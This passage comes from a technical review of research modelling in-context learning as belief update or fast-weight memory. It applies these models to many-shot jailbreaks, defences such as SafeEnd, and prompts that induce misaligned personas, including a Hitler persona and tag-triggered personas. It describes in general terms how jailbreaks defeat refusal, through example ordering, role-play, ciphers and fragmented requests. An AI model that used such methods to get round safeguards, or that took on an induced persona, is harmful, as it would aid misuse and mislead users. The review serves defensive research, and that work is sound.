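The main tests covered five personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning) in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models had to answer whether they would say a given statement, after seeing examples in the prompt of an assistant answering in character. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating one word.

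For each persona and model, Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and used 29 steering strengths. This gave 725 averages, each over 100 random prompts. They fitted the four constants to these averages, then tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fit. The table gives the correlations between the predictions and the results.

| Model | Behaviour | Transition point |
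|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also reached 0.98 for behaviour on Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. For traits that models already tend to endorse, such as an interest in science, it reached 0.87.

These are high correlations for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the held-out strengths lay between others the researchers had measured for the same persona, model and numbers of examples. A predicted curve can also correlate highly with the measured one if it rises in roughly the right place, even if its values are somewhat off. Bigelow and colleagues did not predict the transition point of a new persona, or use behaviour at 10 examples to forecast behaviour at 100.

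Arora and colleagues tried to forecast how their small networks would behave on long prompts from their behaviour on short ones. They fitted four formulas to the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049, against 0.062 to 0.114 for the others. They also fitted the formulas to whole curves from seven real instruction-tuned models, where most differences between the four were not statistically significant. They conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but they don't claim to have shown that the models perform it.

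The yes/no format leaves out most of what a language model does. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task with three labels, where the prompt gave the labels new meanings, and reached a correlation of 0.96. Even there, only the usual labelling and the new one competed. In open conversation, many behaviours compete and nobody can count the examples. *Stories in Space* (2026) follows a model's beliefs as it reads free text and reports smooth paths through a low-dimensional space. But it notes that the amount of evidence varies enormously between texts, which makes the dynamics hard to model directly.

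Someone has to measure $b$ and the other constants before the formula can predict anything. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) partly explains $b$. It applies the same expression for the transition point to models that infer the structure of a graph from examples, and proposes that more complex hypotheses start with lower odds, though the penalty for complexity is still a fitted number. No such rule exists for refusal, where the starting odds depend on how a developer trained the model.

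Finally, the formula describes averages and fits them better than it fits the raw data. An attacker can try many prompts and keep the one that works, so a model might fail well before its average transition point.

Steering beyond a certain strength made answers drift towards chance whatever the context, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) give one possible reason in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They had Llama-3.2-1B read numbers drawn from a bell curve and predict the next one, and found that the activations for different averages lay along a curved path. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 took the activations off this path, so the predictions at the halfway point were much too spread out. Steering along the path kept the spread closer to what it should have been.

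### Is it really Bayesian inference?

Under exact Bayesian inference, the order of independent examples should make no difference. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a consequence of this requirement, and *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concludes that models are not exact Bayesian predictors because they fail to meet it. Sensitivity to order was also evidence against the batch gradient descent account of in-context learning. The persona experiments could not detect this sensitivity because they averaged over 100 random prompts, which removes most of the effect of order.

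Models can also respond to change faster than the simplest Bayesian observer would. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand numbers averaging 300, then numbers averaging 700. That observer, assuming a single unchanging source, would average all the numbers and still predict about 336 after 100 numbers from the new source. The model moved to the new average much faster. Its predictions became more spread out at first and took about 300 tokens to settle. When the source switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to the later switches.

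An observer who expected the source to change would also discount old numbers, so the result doesn't refute every Bayesian account. But it shows how easily such an account can accommodate a surprise by giving the model a different assumption about the world. The discount matters for goals because, if recent evidence counts for more, a few refusals after a long run of compliance might restore the trained behaviour, and a short run of compliance might overturn a long record of refusals. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) similarly treats harmless examples as counter-evidence, but the formula of Bigelow and colleagues uses only a single count, $N$, and doesn't account for the order of the examples.

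In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much evidence supports a belief. They used coin tosses, for which the right answer is known. An observer who starts with no preference and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give the next head a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, that is 0.74. If 16 more tosses bring only 4 heads, it should fall to 0.65. An observer who saw only the 16 new tosses would say 0.28. So two observers can give the same answer now and react very differently to the same new evidence.

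Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion weights, either a list of tosses or a summary with the counts. They then used the effect of new tosses to work out how many tosses the earlier belief was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses are worth 64 in either form. For the models, they were worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first reasoned in writing and wrote down the counts, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67.

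These models were therefore poor at keeping track of how much evidence they had unless the amount was written in their context. This matters for agents that replace their history with a summary, because the summary may preserve an agent's current answer but make it easier or harder to overturn. Checking the answer alone would not reveal this change.

### Why models follow their context at all

The formula assumes that examples count as evidence. A model could instead ignore them and rely on what is stored in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. Which strategy it uses depends on its training. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025; ICLR 2026) compares the two strategies to flexible and fixed traits in biology. Water fleas grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from a predator. Such flexibility helps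 when conditions vary and the signal is reliable. In stable conditions, evolution tends to fix the trait in the genes.

The researchers trained four-layer transformers on two tasks. In the first, the model labelled a handwritten character as 0 or 1. The prompt contained two labelled characters, one of which matched the character in question, so the model could copy that label or recall one from its slow weights. The researchers controlled how often the true labels changed during training and how often the prompt's labels were correct. In the second task, the model predicted points on a wave from ten examples, with similar controls. The researchers then tested the models on prompts that contradicted what was stored in their slow weights, which is a small version of the conflict between a prompt and a safeguard.

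The biological pattern mostly held. Models tended to rely on their slow weights when the right answers stayed the same throughout training, and they followed the prompt when the answers kept changing and the prompt was reliable. The exception was the character task with a prompt that was always right, where models kept following the prompt even when the labels never changed, because copying was easy and carried no penalty.

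The preference could also shift during training. With stable labels, models on the character task at first followed the prompt and later came to rely on their weights. On the wave task, with moderate stability, they relied on their weights first and the prompt later. Ku and colleagues attribute this to models first adopting whichever strategy is easier to learn. When they cut the number of characters, which made the labels easier to memorise, the order on the character task reversed.

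Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers on a fixed set of tasks, such as guessing the mix of balls in an urn. As in Gibson and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on few tasks relied on what they had memorised, while those trained on many could handle new ones. Networks trained on an intermediate number first acquired this general ability and then lost it as training continued. Memorising gives better predictions on the training tasks but requires a more complex solution. A formula that weighed accuracy against complexity, with three fitted constants, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

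Ordinary text resembles the changeable environment with a reliable prompt, because authors and subjects vary between documents and a document's opening is usually the best guide to the rest. Training on such text therefore rewards a model for following its context. Refusal requires the opposite habit, because the right response to a harmful request stays the same no matter how many compliant examples precede it. By this reasoning, developers should train models on prompts where following the examples is a mistake.

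Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to ten harmful dialogues, and the slope barely moved. The toy networks learned from the start that a prompt could mislead them, whereas Claude 2.0 got its corrective training late, on a narrow set of cases, after learning from a vast amount of text that following the context works. Anil and colleagues also point out that the circuits behind the attack may be the same ones that make in-context learning useful, in which case it would be hard to weaken the attack without harming in-context learning.

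The transformer architecture may make it harder for a model to be good at both recalling what it learned in training and using its context. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, found that small transformers with good recall grouped their activations by item, while those that used context well grouped them by what the context said about the item. Networks rarely did both well. With the same training, 12-layer networks used context better than 4-layer ones but had worse recall. A redesigned network that encoded the context and the item separately did well at both on simple tasks. If the same design worked in language models, a developer might be able to strengthen a stored disposition without making the model worse at learning from its prompt, but nobody has tested this on refusal.

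### Can both accounts be right?

The fast-weight account describes how a model might store the result of the computation in the Bayesian account. Suppose that each example writes a small push towards the new behaviour into memory, and that a query reads out the total. If this total plus a constant $b$ from the slow weights determines the log odds, the result is $b+\gamma N$, which is the belief formula without its discount. A steering vector added to the same total contributes $am$. A network with additive writes could therefore carry out the inference without representing a probability.

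This also weakens one argument for the belief model. Bigelow and colleagues correctly predicted that the effects of examples and steering would add on a logarithmic scale, but the same would happen in any network that sums its inputs and reads the total along a line. Their own derivation of the steering term relies on the geometry of activations.

Neither account explains the discount from first principles. Bigelow and colleagues took it from the observed power laws. Additive writes of the same example would give $\alpha=0$, while the delta rule and a single softmax head would make the effect plateau. Anil and colleagues looked for a mechanism in induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. In a simplified model, they found two mechanisms that produce power laws, but did not check whether real models use either one.

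The belief model has the better record so far because it predicted transition points at steering strengths it had not been fitted to. The fast-weight account has no comparable prediction, though *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) applies a related idea to jailbreaks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) suggests how the two accounts might connect. It represents a model's activations as a mixture of vectors, one per persona, and treats the proportions as the model's belief. An account of how attention changes those proportions would explain both the belief and how it is stored.

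The Bayesian and additive-memory accounts disagree about examples that resemble the question but don't indicate which character is answering. Suppose the trained assistant and the psychopathic persona would both say "Yes" to a set of statements. Those answers don't favour either character, so under Bayes's rule they should leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. An additive memory would store "Yes" under keys similar to that of the next question, which would push the model towards "Yes" regardless of which character would give that answer. If neutral examples have more effect when they resemble the question, the belief formula is leaving out the effect of similarity.

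Another test is to vary memory size. The belief formula has no term for it, but unrelated text can crowd out or fade earlier examples in a fixed-size memory. Researchers could train two models on the same text, one with softmax attention and one with a small fixed-size memory, and insert neutral passages between the examples and the question. A Bayesian model might also discount old evidence, but the discount should depend on what the model learned about text, not on its memory capacity. If shrinking the memory moved the transition point while the models were equally good at short prompts, the storage mechanism would be affecting the outcome.

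The coin experiments hint that architecture matters. Li and colleagues steered models to the answer that a list of tosses would have produced. In two models with 8 billion weights, 16 new tosses undid the change, but a neutral passage of about the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, the steered answer persisted. One explanation is that attention goes back to the text, which doesn't support the steered answer, while a recurrent state carries the altered value forward. But the hybrid is also larger and was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recurrent layers.

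## Does reading context as weight change explain many-shot jailbreaks?

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can undo its training to refuse. If a long run of harmful examples in a prompt acts as a temporary version of that fine-tuning, the fast-weight account would explain why many-shot jailbreaks get stronger with more examples, and it might suggest how to stop them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* makes this argument and bases a defence on it. The defence did very well in the paper's tests, but the argument is much weaker, and some of the paper's results count against it.

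### A drift away from refusal

The researchers recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single harmful and harmless prompts, and plotted them along the two directions in which each model's activations varied most. The harmful prompts were separate from the harmless ones. The researchers then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of harmful compliance before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activation at the end of the request. With one example, the activation stayed among the harmful prompts, which the models refuse. It moved closer to the harmless prompts with each increase in the number of examples, and with 16 it was entirely on the harmless side.

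This is good evidence that the effect builds up, but weaker evidence of how it does. The researchers call the drift near-linear, yet the number of examples doubled at each step. If the steps on the map were about equal, the last eight examples together moved the request no further than the second example did, which doesn't fit equal additive writes. The researchers also report no comparison with harmless dialogues of the same length, so part of the drift could occur in any long conversation.

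### The argument from gradient descent

Let $Z(x)$ be the activation for a request $x$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of rates at which it changes with each of the model's weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the model's loss on the $i$-th harmful answer. If someone fine-tuned the model with one small gradient step of size $\eta$, averaged over $N$ examples, the activation would change by approximately

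$$\Delta Z(x)\approx-\eta\,J(x)\,\frac{g_1+g_2+\dots+g_N}{N}.$$

This is a standard first-order approximation, and it is correct for a model that has taken a gradient step. The paper then defines the prompted model's activation as the activation after this step. This assumes the disputed claim that the derivation is meant to support, that a prompt acts like a gradient step on its examples. The paper also cites the implicit weight patch, but that patch exists for every context, whether or not the context acts like training. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would be to fine-tune a model on the same harmful examples and see whether its activations move in the same direction as they do with the prompt.

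The formula doesn't predict the build-up it is meant to explain. Because it divides by $N$, it gives the examples' average push on the activation. If each example pushes equally, sixteen move the activation as far as one. The shift would grow with the number of examples only if $\eta$ grew too, and nothing in the derivation implies that it should. The paper's separate formula for real fine-tuning adds up the gradients without dividing by $N$, so the two formulas differ in how the effect depends on the number of examples.

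### One refusal at the end

The researchers reason that if harmful examples act as harmful training, a refusal should act as a corrective step. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example, a harmful request with a short refusal, between the user's request and the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, on which the many-shot attack succeeded. In-context defence adds ten refusal examples to the prompt, goal prioritisation generates several answers and ranks them, and MUSE is a form of safety fine-tuning.

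| Model | No defence | In-context defence | Goal prioritisation | MUSE | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | 9.3 | – | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | 9.4 | – | 4.2 |

The paper labels these results as coming from prompts with 32 examples, but the undefended figures for Llama and Qwen match the peaks it reports elsewhere for 64 and 256 examples, so the length of the attacks in this comparison is uncertain. In a separate test on four models, SafeEnd kept the success rate at or below about 4 percent at every length tested, from 32 to 256 examples.

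SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, compared with 32.1 after MUSE. No score fell by more than 0.3 points on GPT-4o or 0.7 on Gemini. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that look harmful, Llama's refusals rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent, while MUSE raised them to 28.0 percent. In the worst case, Qwen's refusals on a set of everyday questions rose from 1.6 to 3.2 percent.

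### What does the refusal change?

The researchers describe the combined effect of the attack and the defence as

$$\Delta Z(x)\approx\Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x)+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x),$$

with the second term pulling the request back towards refusal. In a model that reads from left to right, this can't happen. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Since the refusal comes after the request, the request's activations are the same with it as without it, in every layer, and $\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is exactly zero. The paper does not discuss this.

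The defence must therefore act at later positions. When the model starts its answer, it can attend to both the request and the refusal. A fast-weight memory allows for this, because a late write changes what later queries retrieve. SafeEnd then works without reversing the measured drift, since the request's representation stays where the harmful examples moved it.

The paper suggests that one refusal can outweigh hundreds of harmful examples because it produces an unusually large gradient. This explanation is also doubtful. The idea comes from *Safety at One Shot*, a 2026 paper by an overlapping team. It fine-tuned models on harmful data, then restored their safety by training on a single safe example, however many harmful examples they had been trained on. The harmful training had already made refusals unlikely, so training on one produced a large gradient. The first-order formula instead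 takes every gradient at the original weights, where refusals are still likely, so a refusal's gradient should be small.

Suppose the original model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99 and the first word of a harmful answer 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's score, before softmax, has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. That is 0.01 for the refusal and 0.99 for the harmful answer. How much of this reaches the activations depends on the rest of the network, but the initial gradient is about a hundred times larger for the harmful example. Updating the weights after each example could fix this imbalance, because the refusal would have a low probability by the time the model reached it, but the total update would no longer be the first-order sum in the paper.

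The position of the refusal also matters more than the formula predicts. With Llama on HarmBench, the attack succeeded 58.0 percent of the time when the refusal came at the start of the context, 42.5 percent in the middle of the harmful examples, and 4.2 percent after the request. A sum of gradients is the same in any order, so the first two figures should be equal. A memory that fades or overwrites old content fits them better. The much larger drop at the end could be due to recency or to the refusal coming after the request. Putting the refusal between the last harmful example and the request would help separate the two, but the test didn't include that position.

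An earlier result suggests that the defence may not need an example. Anil and colleagues tested two defences against an attack with 205 harmful examples. Refusal examples at the start of the prompt lowered the attack's success rate only from 61 to 54 percent. Warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2 percent, although they contained no request or refusal for the model to imitate.

SafeEnd also stopped attacks that don't rely on a run of harmful examples. Crescendo escalates a conversation gradually, and X-Teaming uses several models to adapt the attack over many turns. With SafeEnd, both had a success rate of zero on all four models. Without it, they had succeeded against GPT-4o 100 and 96.2 percent of the time on one set of requests. So the defence worked at least as well when there was no run of examples to counteract. A simpler explanation is that safety text just before the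 answer restores the trained behaviour, whatever came earlier.

### Refusals as counter-evidence

A belief account also predicts that refusals help, and it did so before SafeEnd. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, introduced refusal examples as a defence. They treated a model as a mixture of a harmful way of responding, with prior probability $\lambda$, and a safe one. Each example shifts the log odds between the two by at least $\Delta$. To bring the model's risk within $\epsilon$ of the purely harmful level, it is enough to have

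$$k\ge\frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln2+\ln\frac1\lambda+\ln\frac1\epsilon\right)$$

harmful examples. For refusals and the purely safe level, $\lambda$ in the formula becomes $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.001$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\Delta=1$, this gives ten harmful examples but only three refusals. Refusals are more efficient here because training already favours the safe mode, and gradients play no part. However, the theorem covers refusals on their own, and does not show that one can cancel hundreds of harmful examples.

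*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* extends this account to contexts that mix harmful and benign examples. If $k_h$ harmful examples each supply evidence $\alpha$ and $k_b$ benign ones each supply $\beta$ against it, the log odds of the harmful mode are

$$\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+k_h\alpha-k_b\beta.$$

The paper predicts that attacks succeed more often when the harmful examples are more numerous, make up a larger share of the context, are stronger, or cover more kinds of harm. All four predictions held in seven models that accept images and text. In text attacks on GPT-5.4, for example, the success rate rose from 10.8 percent with no examples to 46.9 percent with twelve. With eight examples, it was 26.2 percent when they covered one kind of harm and 41.9 percent when they covered eight kinds.

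These predictions are only about direction, and most of them could also follow from an implicit fine-tuning account. The formula more specifically implies that each harmful example adds the same evidence, which has less support. If the harmful mode always gave a harmful answer and the safe mode never did, the first four examples would have raised GPT-5.4's log odds by 1.2, the next four by 0.3 and the last four by 0.5. Less extreme assumptions about the two modes might explain part of this slowdown, but Bigelow and colleagues also needed a discount in their persona experiments.

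The paper's defence inserts benign examples just before the request when a separate detector finds the risk uncertain. For text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the attack success rate from 53.1 to 24.4 percent, while always inserting the examples lowered it to 36.5 percent. Ordinary performance also fell less, by 0.6 points instead of 1.8. But the system can refuse outright when the detector finds the risk high, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the benign examples acting as counter-evidence.

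### Losing sight of the request

A third account is that jailbreaks reduce the model's attention to the harmful request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the request receives just before the model begins its answer, as a ratio to the attention it receives without the attack. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 as an automatic search improved a string of text added after the request.

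They then took complete attacks of three kinds (added strings, persuasive templates and many-shot prompts) and replaced parts of them with a meaningless placeholder. In all four models they tested, the more of the attack they left intact, the more often it succeeded and the less attention the request received. The placeholders kept the length roughly constant, but any meaningful text might draw more attention than a placeholder. A comparison with harmless text of the same length would have tested this.

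Attention slipping fits the softmax version of the fast-weight account, in which all the stored tokens compete for a fixed total of attention. Hu and colleagues also based a defence on it, sharpening the softmax so that the best matches got larger shares. The defence lowered the average success rate to 51 percent on a set of attacks that had all succeeded before. The models' win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests fell from 83.2 to 80.7 percent.

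Like SafeEnd, this defence doesn't establish the mechanism behind it. The researchers suggest that sharpening might return attention to the harmful request, which would trigger a refusal. Alternatively, it might concentrate attention on the attack text, so that the model misses what the user wants and gives a useless answer. Both would lower the attack's success rate, even though they shift attention in opposite directions. The request's share of attention also can't be the whole explanation, because SafeEnd prevents the jailbreak by adding a refusal after the request, even though the added text competes with the request for attention.

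### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts predict that long attacks can work and that some intervention in the context or the attention will help. They differ on more specific questions.

| Question | Implicit fine-tuning (first-order) | Posterior reweighting | Attention slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order of the examples matter? | No | No, if they are independent | Yes, if position affects attention |
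| Does neutral filler weaken refusal? | Only if training on it would | No | Yes, if it draws attention from the request |
| Do activations move as they would in real fine-tuning? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The order of the examples strongly affects compliance in most models. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave four models 32 harmful examples and 32 harmless ones, in which an assistant helped with an ordinary request. Putting the harmful examples last instead of first raised compliance with a new harmful request by about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. GPT-OSS-20B resisted in every order. Putting the harmful examples in the middle had almost the same effect as putting them first, so compliance depended on whether any of them were close to the request.

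*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* concludes that evidence counts regardless of when it appears, but its test spread the same examples over several turns of a conversation without changing which kind came last. Dai and Patel's results therefore count against the simple versions of both the gradient and the belief accounts. Giving recent examples more weight could repair either account, but both would then make the same prediction about order, so a test of order would no longer distinguish them.

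Dai and Patel also kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added more harmless ones. If each helpful answer simply stored a push towards helping, compliance with harmful requests should rise. Compliance fell in Llama and Gemma, showed no significant change in OLMo and rose very slightly in GPT-OSS. A belief account predicts no change if the safe and harmful modes would both answer an ordinary request, and a fall if ordinary requests are evidence of an ordinary assistant. Compliance could also fall because the added examples take some attention away from the harmful ones.

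Training can change how a model responds to the same examples. An earlier version of OLMo, after supervised fine-tuning only, complied more when given more harmless examples. The effect disappeared after the next stage, direct preference optimisation. None of the three accounts predicts this from the examples alone.

More examples also don't always have more effect. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance stayed low with up to 128 examples. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (Xhonneux, 2024) found that the probability of a harmful answer in Llama models rose and then levelled off, even with very many examples. A plateau fits the delta rule or a single softmax head better than it fits unlimited additive writes.

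The evidence on filler is harder to interpret. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the context mattered more than the number of examples or how harmful they were. Harmless examples and even meaningless text worked about as well as harmful examples, and sometimes better. As the context grew longer, the attacks' success rate rose, fell and rose again. Taken alone, these results would suggest that long contexts weaken refusal without teaching the model anything.

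But the prompts in those experiments also included an instruction giving the model a role intended to weaken its refusals. The models mostly resisted when given a safe instruction instead. The role instruction may have pushed them towards compliance while the length of the context weakened whatever opposed it. Dai and Patel used examples without such an instruction, and the harmful content of the examples clearly mattered in three of their four models. Separating the effect of length from that of content requires several kinds of filler. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) has a suitable design for testing AI agents. It pads their tasks with random tokens, unrelated fiction, encyclopedia articles on the same topic or descriptions of other tasks.

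### Jailbreaks without a run of examples

Many jailbreaks fit in one message. Wei and colleagues list attacks that set up a fictional scene, ask the model to play an unrestricted character, or hide the request in a cipher, program code or a language that is rare in training data. None of these needs a series of examples, so a gradient account has no sequence of updates to add up. The SafeEnd researchers limit their analysis to attacks with explicit harmful examples, and say that tool use or subtle shifts of intent may involve other mechanisms.

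A belief account can extend to role-play, because one sentence describing a character may be as much evidence as many examples of its behaviour. Disguise is different, because if a model doesn't recognise an encoded request as harmful, its tendency to refuse may be as strong as ever but not apply. The same can happen when the harmful aim is never stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests this by splitting each of 100 harmful requests into fragments, which the model has to combine to work out their purpose. The fragments appear alone in one condition and are scattered through the text of a book in others. No condition includes examples of compliance in the context.

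Experiments that combine attacks also suggest that different jailbreaks don't all add to a single total. Anil and colleagues added two other kinds of jailbreak to many-shot prompts. One, which sets the request against a competing instruction, made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length. The other, a string of characters found by automatic search, had a very large effect when there were no examples but a much smaller one in long prompts. The researchers suspect that such a string works only at a particular place in the prompt. If so, its effect depends on details of the text other than the number of examples, and a model's transition point would not measure how well the model resists this kind of attack.

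## Can examples in the context change a model's persona?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much worse behaviour elsewhere (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

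If a prompt acts like a temporary round of training, examples in the context should be able to change a model's persona as training can. In a many-shot jailbreak, the examples show the behaviour the attacker wants, so the model only has to continue it. A broad change of character is a harder test of this idea, because the model has to behave in ways that none of the examples show.

### A persona from harmless facts

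Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, filled a prompt with questions and first-person answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. One answer gave a birthplace in Austria near the German border, and others covered favourite music or daily habits. Each answer was harmless and, on its own, not enough to identify him. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B five questions about its identity, such as its mother's name, and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations. A second model judged whether the answers fitted the persona and scored their alignment from 0 to 100.

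With about six facts, Llama identified as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it did so almost always. The rise followed the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues' belief model. Alignment scores on the five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53, and the researchers also report scores of only 20 to 30 with 32 facts. On a wider set of 38 questions, alignment fell from about 91 to 74. The persona had relatively little effect on answers to many of those questions, especially the ones about AI and society.

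None of the facts in the prompt concerned ethics or politics, so Llama could not have copied the harmful views from them. The views must have come from its slow weights, as they would if the context had selected one of the characters the model learned in pre-training. A fast-weight memory that held only answers about music and birthplaces would have nothing useful to return for a question about gender roles, so the stored values would also have to include information about who is speaking.

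The examples may not need to be about the speaker. In the post *I am large, I contain multitudes*, Radmard reports that models can infer a persona from "Yes" and "No" answers to nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. The models then answered safety questions in keeping with that persona, though these were unrelated in meaning to the nonsense. This fits the belief account well, since an answer to any question can be evidence about who gave it.

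How much context it takes to change a persona depends on both the model and the persona, so one number can't summarise a model's resistance. With the Hitler facts, Qwen3-Next 80B changed more slowly than Llama, and GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant. GPT-4.1 came to identify as Hitler about 90 percent of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. The order reversed with examples based on the Terminator, who is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995, and GPT-4.1 changed more readily than Llama. When the prompt set the year as 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44 percent of the time after one example and eventually 70 to 79 percent, while Llama reached about 30 percent with 32 examples.

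Six facts is also far from typical. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method on Llama with ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model took on the persona in 10 percent of its answers with six facts and in 50 percent with 32. Well-known characters reached 80 to 100 percent, while obscure ones stayed at zero. The belief formula can accommodate this difference by giving famous figures better prior odds or by letting each fact about them count for more, but it doesn't determine which explanation is right.

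Berczi and colleagues tried lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, with up to 90 examples, and saw essentially no change of persona. They took these lists from an earlier study of fine-tuning, in which training on archaic bird names had made a model behave like someone living in the 1800s. So the same kind of data can change a model's persona through training but fail to do so through context. Berczi and colleagues suggest that context works only when the examples point to a coherent character that is common in the pre-training data. That explains why famous people are easier to evoke, but it doesn't fully explain the bird-name result, since fine-tuning on those names did produce a nineteenth-century character.

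### Can context undo a trained persona?

Berczi and colleagues also tested whether context could counteract training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for five epochs, or passes through the data, and then gave it contrary examples. In one, the assistant is asked whether it wears glasses and replies that, as an AI, it has no physical form. After two epochs of training, when the model identified as Hitler 71 percent of the time, the contrary examples recovered 68 percent of the alignment it had lost. After five epochs, when it identified as Hitler 99 percent of the time, they recovered only 14 percent.

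The researchers propose that training and context act on a single scale:

$$\log(\text{odds of the persona}) = b + \Delta_{\text{training}} + \Delta_{\text{context}}.$$

Here $b$ is the persona's starting log odds before fine-tuning, and the other two terms are the shifts from fine-tuning and from the prompt. The paper interprets the weaker recovery after five epochs as a sign that the persona had "crystallised".

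A rough calculation suggests that no extra hardening is needed to explain the smaller recovery after five epochs. The persona's rate was 71 percent after two epochs and 99 percent after five, or 0.9 and 4.6 in log odds. If the lost alignment is proportional to how often the persona appears, recovering 68 percent of it after two epochs means lowering the persona's rate from 71 to 23 percent, a shift of 2.1 in log odds. The same shift after five epochs would lower the rate from 99 to 92 percent and recover about 7 percent of the lost alignment. The actual recovery was twice that. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in rates near 100 percent, and a true rate of 98 percent would raise it to 13 percent. Still, context worked at least as well after the longer training as a constant shift in log odds predicts. More contrary examples might have reversed the persona even after five epochs, unless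 their effect had already levelled off.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a similar test of system prompts against training, using refusal. Qwen3-4B accepted no harmful requests by default, but accepted 76 percent of them under a system prompt instructing it to accept. After it was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them by default, but only 26 percent under a system prompt instructing it to refuse. In both cases, the prompt greatly changed the model's trained behaviour but did not fully override it.

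In the reversal experiment, when GPT-4.1 had been fine-tuned for one or two epochs, the first four to eight contrary examples made it identify as Hitler more often, although every one of them described an AI assistant. Simply adding up the content of the examples doesn't explain this increase. Berczi and colleagues think that the question-and-answer format itself brought out the persona because it resembled the fine-tuning data, until the content of the answers outweighed it.

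### Personas behind a tag

Berczi and colleagues tested such cues by putting two sets of examples in one prompt. The Hitler facts had a marker at the start and end, while an equal number of ordinary AI answers had none. Llama took on the persona nearly 100 percent of the time when a new question had the markers, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. The pattern reversed when the researchers moved the markers to the AI answers, so the markers caused the difference.

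An additive memory can do this if the tag is part of the key. Let the first number in a key represent what all the examples have in common, and let the second represent the tag, with a positive value when the tag is present and a negative one when it is absent. Tagged text then has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and untagged text $(0.6, -0.8)$. Each key has length 1, and their dot product is $-0.28$. Suppose that each Hitler fact stores $+1$ under the tagged key and each AI answer stores $-1$ under the untagged one. After $n$ of each, a tagged question returns

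$$n(1) - n(-0.28) = 1.28n,$$

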